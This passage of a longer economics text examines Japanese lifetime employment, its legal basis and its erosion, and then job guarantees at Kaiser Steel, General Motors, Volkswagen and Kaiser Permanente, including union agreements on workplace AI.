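Lincoln Electric's guarantee is a written plan that the company can end with six months' notice. Large Japanese companies have made a bigger promise, but seldom in writing. They hire regular employees straight from school or university, and both sides understand that the company will not dismiss them before the mandatory retirement age, which was once 55 and is now usually 60 or 65. This custom was tested when Japan's stock and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s and the economy then grew very slowly for more than a decade.

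### An unwritten promise

The American writer James Abegglen made Japanese "lifetime employment" famous in a 1958 book. He considered it an inefficient leftover from feudal times (Kambayashi and Kato, *Long-term Employment in Japan*, 2026). Researchers who tested the idea in the 1980s found that very few Japanese spent their whole working lives with one employer, though many stayed for 10 or 15 years. In a 2012 government survey, 50.1 percent of men and 24.3 percent of women aged 45 to 54 met the definition of lifetime employment used by AOTS (2016), a Japanese training organization.

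The promise came mainly from large companies and went mainly to men. It covered factory workers as well as managers, but excluded the part-time, fixed-term and agency staff (called non-regular workers) who often work beside them.

Under lifetime employment, the employee agrees to learn whatever skills the company needs and to change roles or cities when told to, and the company agrees to train the employee and find work for them for the next 35 or 40 years. These promises would be hard to write into a contract. *Japanese Lifetime Employment* (Moriguchi and Ono, 2004) describes the arrangement as an exchange of trust, goodwill and commitment. An essay from Keio University points out that Japan's Civil Code treats employment as a trade of work for pay, whereas companies treat it as membership.

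According to *Japanese-Style Human Resource Management and Its Historical Origins* (Moriguchi, 2014), even union contracts contained no explicit guarantee of lifetime employment. Workers relied instead on their enterprise union, which represents only the regular employees of one company. Its leaders meet managers in joint committees, hear about plans early and help to arrange transfers. This reduces the clarity problem that Gibbons and Henderson described, because the union can judge whether a slump is real before it accuses the company of cheating.

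Companies also have several ways to save money without dismissing anyone. Regular employees usually receive part of their pay as bonuses twice a year. If the bonuses add up to four months' salary, halving them cuts a year's pay by one-eighth. A company can lend employees to a supplier or subsidiary, or transfer them there permanently. *The Japan Model and the future of employment and wage systems* notes that many employees of major companies spend significant parts of their careers at other companies, so the custom does not really guarantee a job within one company. When these measures are not enough, the company offers money to people who retire early.

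### Origins in war, depression and strikes

Around 1900, Japanese factory workers changed employers often. Moriguchi reports that the average worker stayed less than a year even in large state-owned factories. During World War I, labor was so scarce that heavy manufacturers began to reward long service with raises, bonuses and larger severance payments. But in the recessions of the 1920s, the same companies dismissed skilled men who had served them for years. Workers had no legal right to strike, and managers alone decided how to apply the new policies.

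Large American companies were making similar promises at the time. By the end of the 1920s, companies that made these promises employed about a fifth of production workers in each country (Moriguchi 2010, *Exploring the Historical Origins of Institutions*). When the Great Depression began, employers in both countries shared out the available work and tried to keep their core workers. As the American slump deepened, most of the American companies broke their promises and dismissed workers en masse. Japan's depression was shorter and milder, and most Japanese employers got through it without mass dismissals.

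This is unusually good evidence on how pledges respond to a shock, because similar promises faced shocks of different sizes. Moriguchi found the same pattern within the United States, where the companies that the Depression hit hardest dropped their programs earlier and more completely. The breach had lasting effects. American workers turned to outside unions and detailed contracts that a third party could enforce, while Japanese companies continued to rely on informal promises.

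After World War II, newly legal Japanese unions won contracts that included employment guarantees, but these lasted only a few years. In 1949 the occupation authorities imposed a severe deflationary policy, and companies announced mass dismissals. Between 1949 and 1954, workers fought the dismissals in long and sometimes violent disputes at companies including Toshiba, Hitachi, Toyota and Nissan. Management won nearly all the major strikes. But the disputes were so expensive that managers became reluctant to dismiss people without consulting the union, and the moderate unions that replaced the radical ones made job security their first demand.

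By the 1960s, large companies routinely cut hours, transferred regular employees, let temporary workers go and asked for early retirements before considering dismissals. Fast growth in those years made this affordable. Some large companies still laid off regular employees after the 1973 oil crisis.

### The courts and the four tests

No Japanese statute guarantees a job until retirement. The Civil Code lets an employer end an open-ended contract with two weeks' notice, and the Labor Standards Act requires 30 days' notice or the equivalent pay. By themselves, these rules give employees about as little protection as Pacific Bell's managers had.

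Judges limited that freedom by treating a dismissal without good reason as an abuse of the employer's right. The Supreme Court adopted this doctrine in 1975. Two years later, it voided the dismissal of a radio announcer in Kochi who had overslept twice in two weeks and missed the early news both times, ruling that the penalty was too harsh.

Lower courts developed four tests for economic dismissals during the slump that followed the oil crisis:

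1. The company must need to reduce its workforce.
2. It must have tried to avoid dismissals, for instance by cutting overtime, halting recruitment, transferring people or seeking volunteers to retire.
3. It must choose whom to dismiss by reasonable criteria and apply them fairly.
4. It must explain its plans to the union or the workers and consult them in good faith.

Some courts have required employers to meet all four tests. Others, especially since about 2000, have weighed the tests together, so a company in desperate trouble may be allowed to consult less.

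The Japanese parliament wrote the general rule into the Labor Standards Act in 2003 and moved it to the Labor Contract Act in 2007. Under it, a dismissal is void if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds and society would not consider it appropriate. The four tests are still case law.

When a Japanese court voids a dismissal, the employment contract is treated as never having ended. If the case took two years, the company owes two years' back pay and still employs the worker. Pacific Bell faced no comparable penalty for ending its policy.

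### What a job-retention rate measures

A ten-year job-retention rate estimates the chance that an employee will still work for the same employer ten years later. Researchers calculate it from two surveys instead of following individuals. In 2012, for example, 56 percent of college-educated men aged 30 to 34 had been with their employer for at least five years. If 45 percent of college-educated men aged 40 to 44 had at least 15 years' service in 2022, the retention rate would be 45/56, or about 80 percent.

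At that rate, a little over 2 percent of employees leave each year, compared with almost 7 percent at a ten-year rate of 50 percent. The measure counts someone who quits for a better job the same as someone whose employer forces them out, and it does not measure pay. It is therefore better evidence of whether long careers survived than of whether employers kept a promise.

In a 2001 study, Takao Kato applied this measure to the first half of the 1990s stagnation and found long-term employment mostly intact. *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years* (Kambayashi and Kato, 2017) compared Japan with the United States. Its Japanese data came from a government survey of more than 400,000 households, taken every five years from 1982 to 2007. For college-educated Japanese men aged 30 to 44 with at least five years' service, the ten-year rate stayed at about 80 percent throughout.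 For comparable Americans aged 30 to 34, it fell from nearly 60 percent in the 1980s to around 40 percent in the 1990s, even though the economy was booming.

The two economists' 2026 study extended the Japanese series to 2022. By then Japan had gone through its two worst recessions since 1980. Output fell by nearly 6 percent in 2009 and by more than 4 percent in 2020. The rate for the college-educated men was still about 80 percent. Men without degrees and women had lower rates, but these had not fallen over the last 25 years either.

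Retention rates cannot separate layoffs from resignations, but the 2017 study also examined job losses caused by employers. It included "recommended" early retirement, which companies could otherwise use to disguise dismissals. In 1997 a Japanese employee with 10 to 14 years' service was 6.9 percentage points less likely to lose a job within a year than a similar employee with under five years' service. The gap in the United States was 4.7 points. By 2007 the gaps had shrunk to 4.9 points in Japan and 2.6 in the United States.

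In 2007, long service still protected Japanese employees more than Americans, but less than it had ten years before. The average Japanese worker was no safer than the average American by then. About 4 percent of Japanese private-sector employees lost their jobs in a year in both 1997 and 2007, while the American figure fell from 6 percent to 3 percent. The two countries' surveys worded the question differently, so the small difference in 2007 means little. The wording is less likely to explain why the risk of job loss fell much more steeply with seniority in Japan.

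### Younger workers and outsiders

Those stable averages leave out people just starting their careers. Among college-educated men aged 20 to 24 with less than five years' service, the ten-year retention rate fell from over 70 percent in the decade after 1982 to about 30 percent in the decade after 2012. Among college-educated women of the same age, it fell from nearly 40 percent to less than 20 percent by the late 1990s.

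The 2017 study found that most of the extra departures among the young were resignations, so employers did not necessarily push these people out. But workers' choices are hard to separate from employers' hiring decisions, because a graduate who can't get a good job is more likely to quit the one they take. The economist Yuji Genda blamed the rising turnover on a shortage of good jobs for young people. When companies stop recruiting to protect their existing staff, they harm people who were never promised job security.

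The share of college-educated men who had been with their employer for at least five years shows whether later generations caught up:

| Year | Ages 30–34 | Ages 40–44 | Ages 50–54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 63% | 67% | 53% |
| 1992 | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| 2002 | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| 2012 | 56% | 68% | 63% |
| 2022 | 52% | 65% | 66% |

Men who were 30 to 34 in 2002 had entered the labor market during the stagnation. Only 60 percent of them had five years' service that year, compared with 68 percent of men that age in 1997. By 2012, when they were 40 to 44, the share had risen to 68 percent. Kambayashi and Kato conclude that the disruption was temporary.

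That conclusion is partly right. Most of these men did settle down, but five years' service is weak evidence of a lifetime job. A man who lost a job at a large company at 30 and joined a small one at 34 would count as settled again by 39, perhaps on worse pay. The figures for men in their early thirties have also kept falling, and nobody can yet know whether the 2022 group will catch up.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. In *Declining Long-Term Employment in Japan* (2013), Kawaguchi and Ueno warned that a second government survey, which employers fill out, may exaggerate job stability because of which employees they report on. *Changes in the Japanese Employment System in the Two Lost Decades* (Hamaaki et al., 2012) acknowledged that earlier studies had found little evidence of major changes, but suggested that employment practices might be changing gradually.

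Retention also fell through the late 1990s among mid-career hires, those aged 30 to 44 with less than five years' service, though it has been stable since. Many companies reserve their best training and promotion prospects for people they hired as graduates, so someone who leaves a lifetime job may never get another.

Non-regular work grew much faster than regular work. In Japan's official labor force survey, non-regular workers made up 15 percent of employees in 1984, 20 percent in 1990, 26 percent in 2000 and 34 percent in 2010. In *Labor-Management Relations during High Economic Growth*, Ebisuno (2014) put the share at 36.7 percent in 2013 and expected it to reach 40 percent soon. The share instead peaked at about 38 percent in 2019 and was 36.8 percent in 2024.

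Much of the growth in non-regular work came from married women taking part-time jobs and retired men returning on short contracts, so not all of it came from companies converting regular jobs. The number of regular employees rose from about 33 million in 1984 to about 38 million in the late 1990s, fell back to about 33 million by 2014, and recovered to 36.5 million by 2024. The loss of about 5 million regular jobs lasted long enough to shape the careers of a generation.

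Non-regular workers absorb shocks because companies let them go first, much like the B men and casuals on the American West Coast docks.

### Paying people to leave

Employees in their fifties are also under more pressure now. They are relatively expensive because pay in Japan tends to rise with age, and many companies have too many of them because they hired heavily in the boom years. Companies usually respond with a "voluntary" retirement drive, offering extra severance to employees above a certain age.

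Such drives used to be a sign of trouble. Tokyo Shoko Research, which monitors Japanese businesses, found that the number of listed companies using them peaked in 2002, near the bottom of the long stagnation. Jiji Press reported on more than 10,000 such departures during the pandemic, and most of the companies involved were losing money.

Profitable companies have since adopted voluntary retirement programs. In 2024, 53 listed companies had sought 9,219 departures by mid-November, three times as many as in 2023, according to *Voluntary Retirements at Japanese Listed Companies Expected to Exceed 10,000 in 2024* (2024). The 2025 total had reached 11,045 by November 10. The Japan Times (2025) reported that 28 of the 41 companies involved that year were profitable, and The Edge Singapore (2025) reported that the profitable companies accounted for 77 percent of the cuts.

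Mitsubishi Electric was expecting a record annual profit when it made its offer to employees aged 53 or older, about a quarter of its workforce. Adnkronos' *More Profit-Making Companies Cutting Jobs in Japan* (2026) reports that 2,378 accepted and that the total across the group would reach about 4,700. Olympus also cut jobs while profitable.

Panasonic, which was also profitable, announced a larger program in May 2025 to cut 10,000 jobs, about half of them outside Japan. News On Japan's *Japanese Companies Turn To Early Retirement* (2026) reports that about 12,000 people applied to leave, though this figure may include job cuts abroad.

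Nissan had a more traditional reason to cut jobs, a loss of about 671 billion yen in the year to March 2025. It then announced that it would cut 20,000 jobs worldwide and close seven of its 17 plants. It later decided to end production at Oppama, near Tokyo, where it had built cars since 1961. Nissan's cuts suggest only that companies relax the custom when they are in serious difficulty, which was already clear after the oil crisis, whereas Panasonic and Mitsubishi Electric could have afforded to keep their employees.

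Their managers were preparing for what they saw as a permanent change. Japan's population is shrinking, and companies want younger staff with different technical skills. Activist investors and the Tokyo Stock Exchange are also demanding higher returns. So far these demands have mostly led to buyouts rather than layoffs like those at Southwest Airlines.

Whether a buyout breaks the promise depends on what happens to people who refuse it. Japan Press Weekly, a publication close to the Japanese Communist Party, quotes a worker who "felt that the interviews would not end until I left". The publication opposes the cuts and one account proves little, but pressing workers to leave through repeated interviews is an old practice. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld damages for two teachers whose employer had repeatedly called them in to urge them to retire.

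Many employees want to leave, but for some of them even a generous buyout may not replace what the job was worth. Some have reportedly received 50 million to 60 million yen (more than $300,000) on top of their normal retirement benefits. Katsuo Okada, a 57-year-old salesman, left a large company after 34 years with two years' extra salary. He then applied for nearly 100 jobs without an offer before finding work at an accounting office in his hometown.

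### Survival or hollowing out?

This record may show that companies preserved lifetime employment for a protected core of workers, or that they weakened it, keeping the name while giving fewer people the job security it used to mean.

If the first reading is correct, established employees should have kept their jobs through the worst recessions, and they did. The proportion of men who belonged to the core should also not have fallen, and among men over 40 it didn't. The share of college-educated men aged 50 to 54 with at least five years' service rose from 53 percent in 1982 to 66 percent in 2022. Later retirement ages explain some of that increase, but the share would have been unlikely to rise if companies were generally pushing out older men.

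The view that lifetime employment is hollowing out fits the evidence on younger men better. They are entering long-term jobs later than their predecessors, and the number of regular jobs fell sharply after the late 1990s. The view fits the evidence on women less well, since the share of college-educated women aged 30 to 34 with at least five years' service rose from 26 percent in 1982 to 45 percent in 2022. Some of these women are long-serving part-timers with no promise of lifetime employment, but many have entered careers that large companies once reserved for men.

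The recent retirement drives are too small to settle the question. Even if all 11,045 people sought by November 2025 were regular employees in Japan, they would be only 0.03 percent of the country's regular employees. The drives matter more as a sign of what profitable companies now consider acceptable. The retention data end in 2022, before the latest wave, so they cannot show whether the protection of older employees has started to fail.

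The evidence so far suggests that the custom has narrowed. Companies protected most of the people who already had lifetime jobs but admitted fewer newcomers, especially during the long stagnation. Lifetime employees also bore some of the cost of their own security through pay restraint, which helped companies keep them, much as shorter hours and smaller bonuses did at Lincoln Electric. Average working hours fell from over 2,100 a year to below 1,800, and real hourly earnings were falling by 1998, although the growth of part-time work exaggerates both declines.

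### How much was custom and how much law?

By the 1960s, before the Supreme Court restricted dismissals, large companies already avoided them by custom. They were also taking many of the steps that courts later expected of employers, such as transfers and voluntary retirement. Judges in effect turned these companies' practices into a standard for all employers, including small and non-union ones that had never promised lifetime jobs.

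Economists disagree about how much the law contributed to retention. Chuma and, separately, Ono and Rebick argued that legal changes after the oil crisis made dismissals harder and the labor market more rigid. Kambayashi and Kawaguchi replied that the legal framework changed little until at least 1997. If they are right, tighter law cannot explain why retention held up in the first years after the crash, though existing law may still have prevented many dismissals.

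Differences between groups suggest that law was only part of the cause of lifetime employment. The same ban on abusive dismissal protects a regular employee hired at 22 and one hired at 35, but the one hired at 35 is much less likely to stay. College-educated men also stay longer than men without degrees. Employers evidently have their own reasons to keep the people they have invested in most. A company that broke its word would find it harder to recruit good graduates, and its remaining employees would have less reason to learn skills that are useful only there.

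The law also reinforced the custom's exclusions. In a 1986 case involving Hitachi Medico, a medical equipment maker, the Supreme Court held that a company could let its fixed-term workers go without first asking regular employees to retire voluntarily. Reforms since then have given long-serving fixed-term workers more protection, including a right to a permanent contract after five years. But employers need not give workers on those contracts the pay or prospects of regular employees.

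For regular employees, the law's clearest effect is to make the promise more expensive to break. A company expecting record profits would struggle to convince a court that it needs to dismiss anyone, so it has to pay people enough that they choose to leave. Measured in years of pay, Okada's extra payment was four times the maximum IBM gave employees it dismissed in the Hudson Valley.

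## Guarantees in union contracts at Kaiser Steel, General Motors, Volkswagen and Kaiser Permanente

A Japanese court can make it expensive for an employer to end a lifetime job. A union contract can do much the same, but only until it expires, when the employer can ask for different terms. Kaiser Steel, General Motors and Volkswagen all signed job guarantees that most of their competitors did not have to match, and all three later lost business to foreign rivals. Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, has an older guarantee and a new agreement on artificial intelligence, which no severe shock has yet tested.

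### Kaiser Steel's sharing plan

After the bitter steel strike of 1959, Kaiser Steel and the United Steelworkers set up a committee to find a way to avoid another. The committee took two years to produce the Long-Range Sharing Plan. In early 1963, 74 percent of the workers who voted at the company's mill in Fontana, California, agreed to try it for four years, Time reported.

Under the plan, Kaiser's workers would automatically get whatever raises the union won from the big Eastern steel companies. Each month they would also receive 32.5 percent of what Kaiser saved by raising productivity or cutting the cost of its supplies. The committee chose that percentage because labor made up about a third of Kaiser's costs. Kaiser would not lay anyone off because of automation, and anyone who had to move to a lower-paid job would keep their old rate of pay for a year.

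The plan measured savings against the company's costs in 1961. In March 1963 Kaiser saved $962,000, of which the workers' share was $312,650 and the company kept $649,350. Divided among 3,930 people, the workers' share comes to $79.55 each, which matches the $79 average Time reported for the first payment. About 7,000 people had voted on the plan, and many of those who received nothing were still on older incentive pay.

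A worker could not count on $79 every month. If the savings had fallen to $300,000, the average payment would have been about $25, and if costs had risen above their 1961 level, there would have been nothing to share. Kaiser could also hold back part of an unusually large pool to pay for future raises, so workers would then be financing some of their own wage increases.

Even so, a percentage protected Kaiser's workers better than a fixed sum would have. They would get nearly a third of the savings, however large, whereas the $29 million that West Coast dockworkers received did not grow with their employers' savings.

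Other steel companies disliked the plan because they thought it limited management's right to decide how to spend its income and would show union officials a company's most private figures. Roger Blough, the chairman of U.S. Steel, doubted that it would influence that summer's contract talks, according to the Medford Mail Tribune (1963). David Cole, an arbitrator who had helped to design the plan, denied that it was a "give-away", since the company kept about two-thirds of the savings. The union's president, David McDonald, was waiting to see how the plan worked before asking other companies for the same terms.

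The job guarantee's main weakness was that it covered only jobs lost to automation. It did not protect workers whose jobs disappeared because customers had bought Japanese steel. The 1960 dock agreement had similarly excluded jobs lost to falling trade. The exclusion mattered more for Kaiser because its mill was far from its American competitors but close to the Pacific ports where foreign steel arrived.

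Cheap imports also strained the sharing formula. They lowered the price Kaiser could charge but not its production costs, so the company could owe its workers a bonus in a month when it lost money. If it then cut output, it would have fewer tons on which to save money, and the bonus would shrink too.

Kaiser stopped making steel at Fontana at the end of 1983 and went bankrupt in 1987. A new company, partly owned by Japan's Kawasaki Steel, took over the rolling mills and supplied them with slabs made elsewhere. The guarantee is best counted as abandoned, because it ended with the jobs and nothing equivalent replaced it. But closing a mill for lack of sales did not break the guarantee's terms. Kaiser's record is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would have kept an expensive promise, but it does show how much depends on which causes of job loss a promise covers.

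### General Motors' Jobs Bank

General Motors (GM) made a broader promise in its 1984 contract with the United Auto Workers (UAW). Workers whose jobs disappeared would enter a Jobs Bank and keep being paid while the company looked for other work for them. The Vindicator's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice* explains that the original aim was to let the Detroit companies install robots and modernize their plants without threatening anyone's job. According to the Sun Journal, the companies hoped the union would stop fighting efficiency measures, while the union hoped the cost of paying idle workers would force the companies to find work for them.

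The jobs bank covered people who lost their jobs through productivity improvements or plant closings, according to WardsAuto, but not those who lost them to falling car sales (Milne-Tyte, 2009, *GM ends its jobs bank program*). The distinction made sense if a sales slump was temporary and the workers would soon be back. But GM was permanently losing customers to Toyota and other rivals, and eventually closed plants as a result. The bank therefore committed GM to paying for some of the longest-lasting job losses, which are the most expensive to insure.

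Accounts of the pay range from about 90 to nearly 100 percent of normal wages. In return, workers were supposed to do something useful, such as taking classes or volunteering, though some sat in a break room watching television. For a long time, workers could stay in the bank indefinitely.

Estimates of its size vary even more. *The Vindicator* put GM's peak at 7,000 to 8,000 workers. *Autoworkers adjust to life without jobs* (2010) gives a combined peak of 25,000 at GM, Ford and Chrysler in the early 1990s. If both are right, Ford and Chrysler together had at least 17,000 workers in their banks, although each company was much smaller than GM. The figures may refer to different years, or one may be wrong.

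Assembly Magazine cited a report that 5,000 to 6,000 GM workers were in the jobs bank, which cost as much as $800 million a year, or $133,000 to $160,000 per worker, presumably including benefits. GM had set aside $2.1 billion for the bank for the 2003–07 contract. At $800 million a year, that money would have lasted about two years and seven months.

Defenders of the bank thought GM got something for this money. Harley Shaiken, a labor specialist at Berkeley, told *The Vindicator* that it raised morale, kept experienced workers and gave people a reason to help improve productivity. Toyota's managers and James Lincoln made the same argument for job security. Job security works best when a company is growing, because people displaced by a machine can move to other jobs. GM was shrinking, so it had few jobs to offer them.

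The jobs bank may also have distorted GM's production decisions. If a worker costs almost the same in a break room as on an assembly line, building one more car adds almost nothing to the wage bill. A company in that position has a reason to keep building cars even when it has to discount them heavily.

GM and the union started to narrow the guarantee before the financial crisis. In 2007 they agreed to move about 400 Michigan workers, mostly in Lansing, out of the jobs bank by offering them transfers or early retirement. The contract they signed that autumn strictly limited the program. By December 2008, GM had only about 1,400 people in the bank.

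That month the US government approved about $17.4 billion in rescue loans for GM and Chrysler, on the condition that they end their jobs banks. GM still needed the union's agreement. Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009) reports that the union gave it in January, a week after accepting the same change at Chrysler. On February 2, GM's remaining 1,600 participants moved to state unemployment benefits and a company supplement, which together came to about 72 percent of their normal wages.

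At the earlier cost per worker, ending the bank saved GM about $210 million to $260 million a year. The company lost about $31 billion in 2008, so the bank accounted for less than 1 percent of the loss. But the bank had become a symbol of waste, and lawmakers would have found it hard to defend lending public money to a company that paid people not to work. GM still went bankrupt in June 2009.

The Jobs Bank counts as abandoned. GM's laid-off workers had long been able to claim supplementary unemployment pay, so that pay, like IBM's severance terms, was not a new promise. But the bank had lasted 25 years, including at least a decade in which GM would probably have liked to end it. It ended only when a lender with the power to let GM fail insisted on it.

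### Volkswagen's German guarantee

Volkswagen's guarantee ruled out compulsory layoffs at its main German plants. It began in the slump of the early 1990s, when the company had roughly 30,000 more workers than it needed. Volkswagen and the metalworkers' union, IG Metall, cut the working week from 36 hours to 28.8, with lower pay, and the company promised in return not to dismiss anyone for lack of work. Lincoln Electric also cuts hours in a slump instead of laying workers off. Volkswagen and IG Metall renewed the guarantee repeatedly over the next three decades.

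Workers at Volkswagen have unusual power to defend such a promise. Their representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the company's executives. They have a majority when they vote with the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder that usually wants to protect local jobs.

In September 2024 Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, announced that he was ending the company's job guarantee, which was due to run through 2029. It had lasted 30 years, since 1994, according to World Socialist Web Site's *VW management, IG Metall union and works council escalate attacks* (2026). Ending it would have allowed layoffs from mid-2025. Sales in Europe had not recovered from the pandemic, and Chinese carmakers were taking Volkswagen's customers in China, once its most profitable market.

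After warning strikes and months of talks, the two sides settled that December. Volkswagen would cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030 without compulsory layoffs and save €1.5 billion a year in labor costs, according to RTTNews' *Volkswagen on track with restructuring plan*. In exchange, it gave its workers a new job guarantee through the end of 2030. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, says they also accepted wage cuts of up to 20 percent.

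The cuts equaled about 27 percent of the roughly 130,000 workers under Volkswagen's German contracts. Spread over six years, they came to about 5,800 jobs a year, or 4.5 percent of that workforce. An employer can usually cut jobs at that rate through retirements and buyouts, and within a year of the deal about 20,000 people had agreed to leave early.

This pledge counts as replaced. The new promise protected people from dismissal much as the old one had, but in exchange the workers accepted lower wages and a much smaller workforce. Blume got much of the saving that layoffs would have produced, without winning the right to lay anyone off.

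The settlement was supposed to last until 2030, but Volkswagen sought further job cuts within two years. In 2025 it fell to third place in China, behind Geely, and a price war there reduced its profits, according to a timeline published by Euronext (2026). New American tariffs raised the cost of selling cars in the United States. Amann, Steitz and Dey report in *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan* that the supervisory board approved a plan in September 2026 to cut about 50,000 more positions worldwide, on top of 50,000 cuts already under way.

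Union representatives voted for the plan. Volkswagen Group's *Supervisory Board approves Future Plan 2030* describes the decision as unanimous. In it, Daniela Cavallo, who heads the works council representing the company's employees, said the plan affirmed job security and economic viability as equally important goals. A month earlier, the headline of *Krise bei VW*, in the trade publication Autohaus, quoted a promise that compulsory layoffs were definitely ruled out.

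Volkswagen's guarantee runs out at the end of 2030. The company said it could not secure future production for four German plants, in Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm, with the gaps starting at different times between 2031 and 2034. Neckarsulm belongs to Audi, which has its own contracts, but the company's plan puts the most serious threat to the other three just after the guarantee ends. Volkswagen is also studying other uses for the plants and plans to settle its European production structure by June 2027.

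Workers may have less power by then, because the supervisory board, through which they had enforced their guarantee, agreed to limit its right of approval to matters important to the whole group. Amann and colleagues report that management had considered calling a special shareholders' meeting to push its plans through against the unions and Lower Saxony. The compromise avoided that meeting, and the shares rose 7.9 percent that day.

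Four weeks later, Volkswagen gave notice to end most of its German union contracts, including the main one on working conditions, ntv reported in *Volkswagen kündigt fast alle Tarifverträge* (2026). IG Metall counted ten, all ending on December 31, 2026. Knauth (2026), in *VW kündigt Tarifverträge*, lists their subjects, which include working hours, vacation, bonuses and protection for older employees, but not job security. German law keeps the terms of an expired contract in force until the two sides agree on something else, so little would change automatically in January.

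Blume wanted employees to work longer weeks without a matching rise in pay. This would reverse the 1994 bargain, when Volkswagen shortened the week to share out the work. If the week goes from 35 hours to 40, as the head of Mercedes has demanded at that company, seven people can do the work of eight. Volkswagen already has too many workers, so longer hours would save it money only if it sold more cars or employed fewer people. If it still can't lay anyone off, it will have to pay more workers to leave.

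### Kaiser Permanente's job security terms

Henry Kaiser, who founded the steel company, also founded the health plan that became Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit with more than 240,000 employees. In 1997, after years of strikes and growing competition, Kaiser Permanente formed a partnership with its unions, and two years later they agreed on the job security terms that still apply.

Kaiser Permanente promised to redeploy displaced employees rather than lay them off. According to the Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999), employees cannot be expected to improve how they work if they might "redesign themselves out of a job". Someone who has to take a lower-paid job keeps their old pay for at least a year, as at Kaiser Steel in 1963. A full-time employee who moved from $40 an hour to $32 would receive about $16,600 more over that year than the new job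 paid, and then drop to the lower rate.

The protection is weaker for an employee whom Kaiser Permanente cannot place in another job. The Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections* reported in 1999 that the employer had to keep such a person on the payroll for a year. That was more generous than most job-security agreements of the time, which let companies dismiss people quickly if they offered severance. SEIU-UHW, which represents Kaiser Permanente workers, tells its members that the year begins only after at least 60 days of talks about alternatives to layoffs.

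The agreement also has a broad escape clause for "extraordinary circumstances". Examples include severe financial losses and "technological changes which impact job classifications", which AI might cause. Kaiser Permanente's leaders decide whether circumstances are extraordinary. If they decide that they are, the two sides must review together what is appropriate. The employer therefore cannot simply cancel the promise, but it can reopen it when the unions would need it most.

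Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) write in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* that the guarantee was especially helpful when Kaiser Permanente introduced electronic medical records. That is encouraging, but electronic records mostly changed how people worked, and demand for health care kept growing, so displaced employees had other jobs to move into, unlike those at GM.

### The 2025 agreement on AI

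In 2025 Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees, negotiated an agreement on AI. The agreement refers to the existing terms of the job guarantee and adds nothing to them. The negotiators seldom discussed job losses in detail because they considered the subject already covered.

The agreement offers workers a say in how Kaiser Permanente uses AI. A task force of five union and five management members will discuss technology projects that affect two or more of the company's regions, and recommend how to introduce them. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers will suggest problems that AI might solve. The agreement also states that AI should complement professional judgment, and that the employer will tell the union, "per local practice", about new AI that monitors productivity or performance.

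None of this lets workers stop a project; the task force can only discuss and recommend. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the statement of principles doesn't set clear, enforceable rules.

Seventeen union and seventeen management representatives worked out the terms between May and August 2025, in six sessions of two or three days each. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before either makes demands. They heard from doctors and researchers, and some used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort through each side's concerns.

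The unions and managers disagreed mainly about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to take part from "inception", when managers first decide what problem a technology should solve. Managers replied that many purchases were confidential, that Kaiser Permanente's regions made their own decisions, and that new ideas came from too many places to catch them all early. One manager also warned that the word would lead to grievances because nobody could say exactly when inception was. The final text promises employee input throughout a technology's life but says the stages "may include" identifying the problem.

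The unions also repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers said producing one might not be feasible. Without it, employees will find it hard to tell whether the employer is consulting them about everything it should. This is the clarity problem that Gibbons and Henderson described. A promise to consult is harder to check than a promise not to lay people off, because employees know when they have lost their jobs but may never learn of a meeting held without them.

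Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark. They observed the talks closely, but Kochan had presented his own ideas to the unions and then to both sides before the talks began, and the agreement reflects some of those ideas. The researchers could not attend management's private meetings, and they acknowledge that their account of what managers wanted is partly guesswork.

The agreement nearly collapsed with the rest of the negotiations. The unions' contract expired on September 30 without a deal on pay, and they struck for five days in October. In January 2026 one of the unions, representing nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, began a four-week strike. In February Kaiser Permanente refused to continue bargaining nationally. The local unions settled in March for 21.5 percent over four years, the same raise Kaiser Permanente had offered in October, and the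 AI terms went into each local contract.

Kaiser Permanente deserves credit for keeping the AI terms after such a bitter dispute. But the terms committed it mainly to meetings and training, so keeping them cost little. It has not yet had to keep them through a severe shock, such as a large financial loss or an AI system that could do most of the work of an occupation.

The partnership's future is also unsettled. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), made to unions in Oregon and Hawaii that March, would keep the 1999 job guarantee in force and extend the unions' local contracts to June 2029. But it would move the frontline teams and workforce planning into a separate document whose initial term ends on December 31, 2026, the same day as the deadline for talks on how to rebuild the partnership. If those talks fail to set a new term, the document lasts as long as the partnership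 agreement. The AI terms depend heavily on the frontline teams, so they could remain in the contracts while the structure meant to carry them out grows weaker.

The negotiators left other questions to the task force. They did not settle who would pass ideas from thousands of local teams to the people who buy technology, whether those buyers would sit on the task force, or how to include the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group whose members will use many of the same systems.

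### AI clauses in other contracts

Most other unions have asked for narrower and more enforceable terms. In 2023, after long strikes, Hollywood's writers and actors won contracts that limited how studios could use AI. Studios may not reduce a writer's credit or pay by treating AI-generated text as a writer's work, and they need an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica of the actor. In July 2025, video game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that included similar rules on consent and payment for replicas.

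These clauses make companies pay for replacing someone, whereas Kaiser Permanente's agreement sets up a process for discussing it. If a performer shows that a company used a replica without permission, an arbitrator can award money. But the protection covers only copies of particular people. A studio that creates an entirely synthetic character may need fewer actors without copying any of them, much as Kaiser Steel could close its mill without breaking its promise about automation.

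UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and casino workers, has technology agreements with large casino and hotel operators and with the catering company Aramark. The Aramark agreement guides local negotiations at the stadiums and convention centers where the company operates. The state of Pennsylvania and the Service Employees International Union chose to run a pilot project and study the results. Kochan and colleagues consider this approach the closest to Kaiser Permanente's. They also note that its agreement contains less about limits that would protect employees than some others do, perhaps because local contracts cover those.

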